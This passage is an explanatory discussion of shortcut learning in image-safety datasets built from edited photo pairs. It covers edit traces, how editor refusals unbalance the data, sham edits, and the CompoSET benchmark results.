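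A classifier trained only on edited images may do worse on ordinary photographs. Keeping the originals in the dataset could help, but every unedited image would then be unsafe. With 1,000 edited safe images, 1,000 edited unsafe ones and 1,000 unedited unsafe ones, a rule based only on the edit trace would correctly label all the safe images and half of the unsafe ones. Adding 1,000 ordinary safe photographs would bring the rule's accuracy back to 50%. However, these photographs show other scenes, so the surroundings may again predict the label among the unedited images. Training on the edited images first and the ordinary photographs afterwards, as Qraitem and colleagues did with synthetic images, would keep the two sources separate.

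### Why reverse edits are hard to get

Editing half of the pairs in each direction is an obvious remedy for most image data, but with safety data every reverse edit creates a new unsafe image. The builder has to store that image securely, reviewers have to look at it, and in some categories making it would be illegal. Companies that offer editors through a website or an API may also refuse the instruction, as Piao and colleagues found with explicit content.

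Refusals can also unbalance a dataset. An editor may add a cigarette but refuse to add a wound, so the share of reverse edits differs between categories, and the edit trace predicts the label within each category. Running an open-weight editor on the builder's own computer avoids a hosted editor's refusals, but it still produces new harmful images. If the builder uses an open-weight editor for the reverse edits and a hosted one for the rest, each editor's trace also reveals the label.

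Sham edits avoid the first problem because they start from an existing unsafe image and add no new danger to it. A hosted editor may still refuse the unsafe photograph itself, or an instruction to draw a different knife. With an open-weight editor, the builder can run the autoencoder alone, which takes no instruction. If a hosted editor's autoencoder isn't public, passing the image through another model's autoencoder would leave a different trace, without any watermark that the company adds to its own edits.

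Using several editors doesn't solve the problem either if they all turn unsafe images safe, because every edited image is still safe. More variety might even teach a classifier a more general shortcut. Wang and colleagues built a system that keeps adding edits from new models to the training data of their forgery detector, so that the detector learns traces that different models share. A safety classifier trained on edits from many models could learn the same traces. Several editors are still useful for testing, because one can be held out, and they do no harm if each one makes the same share of safe and unsafe images.

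### Generating both images

The builder can also avoid photographs. For *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona generated 80 everyday scenes with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and had the same model edit them, which gave 1,776 pairs. They told the model to keep the background, lighting, camera angle and all other objects identical. One of the two researchers then checked every result by hand. Both images in a pair come from the same generator, so neither has camera grain or a history of compression.

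The two images in a pair differ in 8.3% of their pixels on average, compared with about 97% in earlier benchmarks that paired separate pictures. To look for unintended changes, Delisle and Perona had a Gemini model examine 300 pairs and then checked everything it flagged. They found a real unintended change in two pairs (0.67%, confidence interval 0.18% to 2.39%).

These figures measure visible changes, not edit traces. The pixel count smooths the images slightly and then ignores differences of up to 10 brightness steps, so it would miss most changes in fine grain. A vision-language model and a human reviewer would probably miss them too.

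Closely matched images can make a benchmark much harder. SigLIP 2, one of the best models on *CompoSET*, matched both images with both captions in 13.9% of the pairs, below the 16.7% expected from guessing. It scored 49.5% on BiVLC, whose paired images differ in many other ways. Delisle and Perona conclude that much of the apparent progress on earlier benchmarks came from such differences. That is plausible, but their scenes also contain about three times as many objects as those in BiVLC, which also makes the task harder.

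In a safety dataset, the second image would still have the trace of an extra pass through the model, as in Banerjee and colleagues' pairs. A sham edit of the first image would give both the same number of passes. The builder could also choose at random which version to generate first, but then half of the unsafe images would be made by adding the danger to a safe image, and the company's model may refuse to make those edits.
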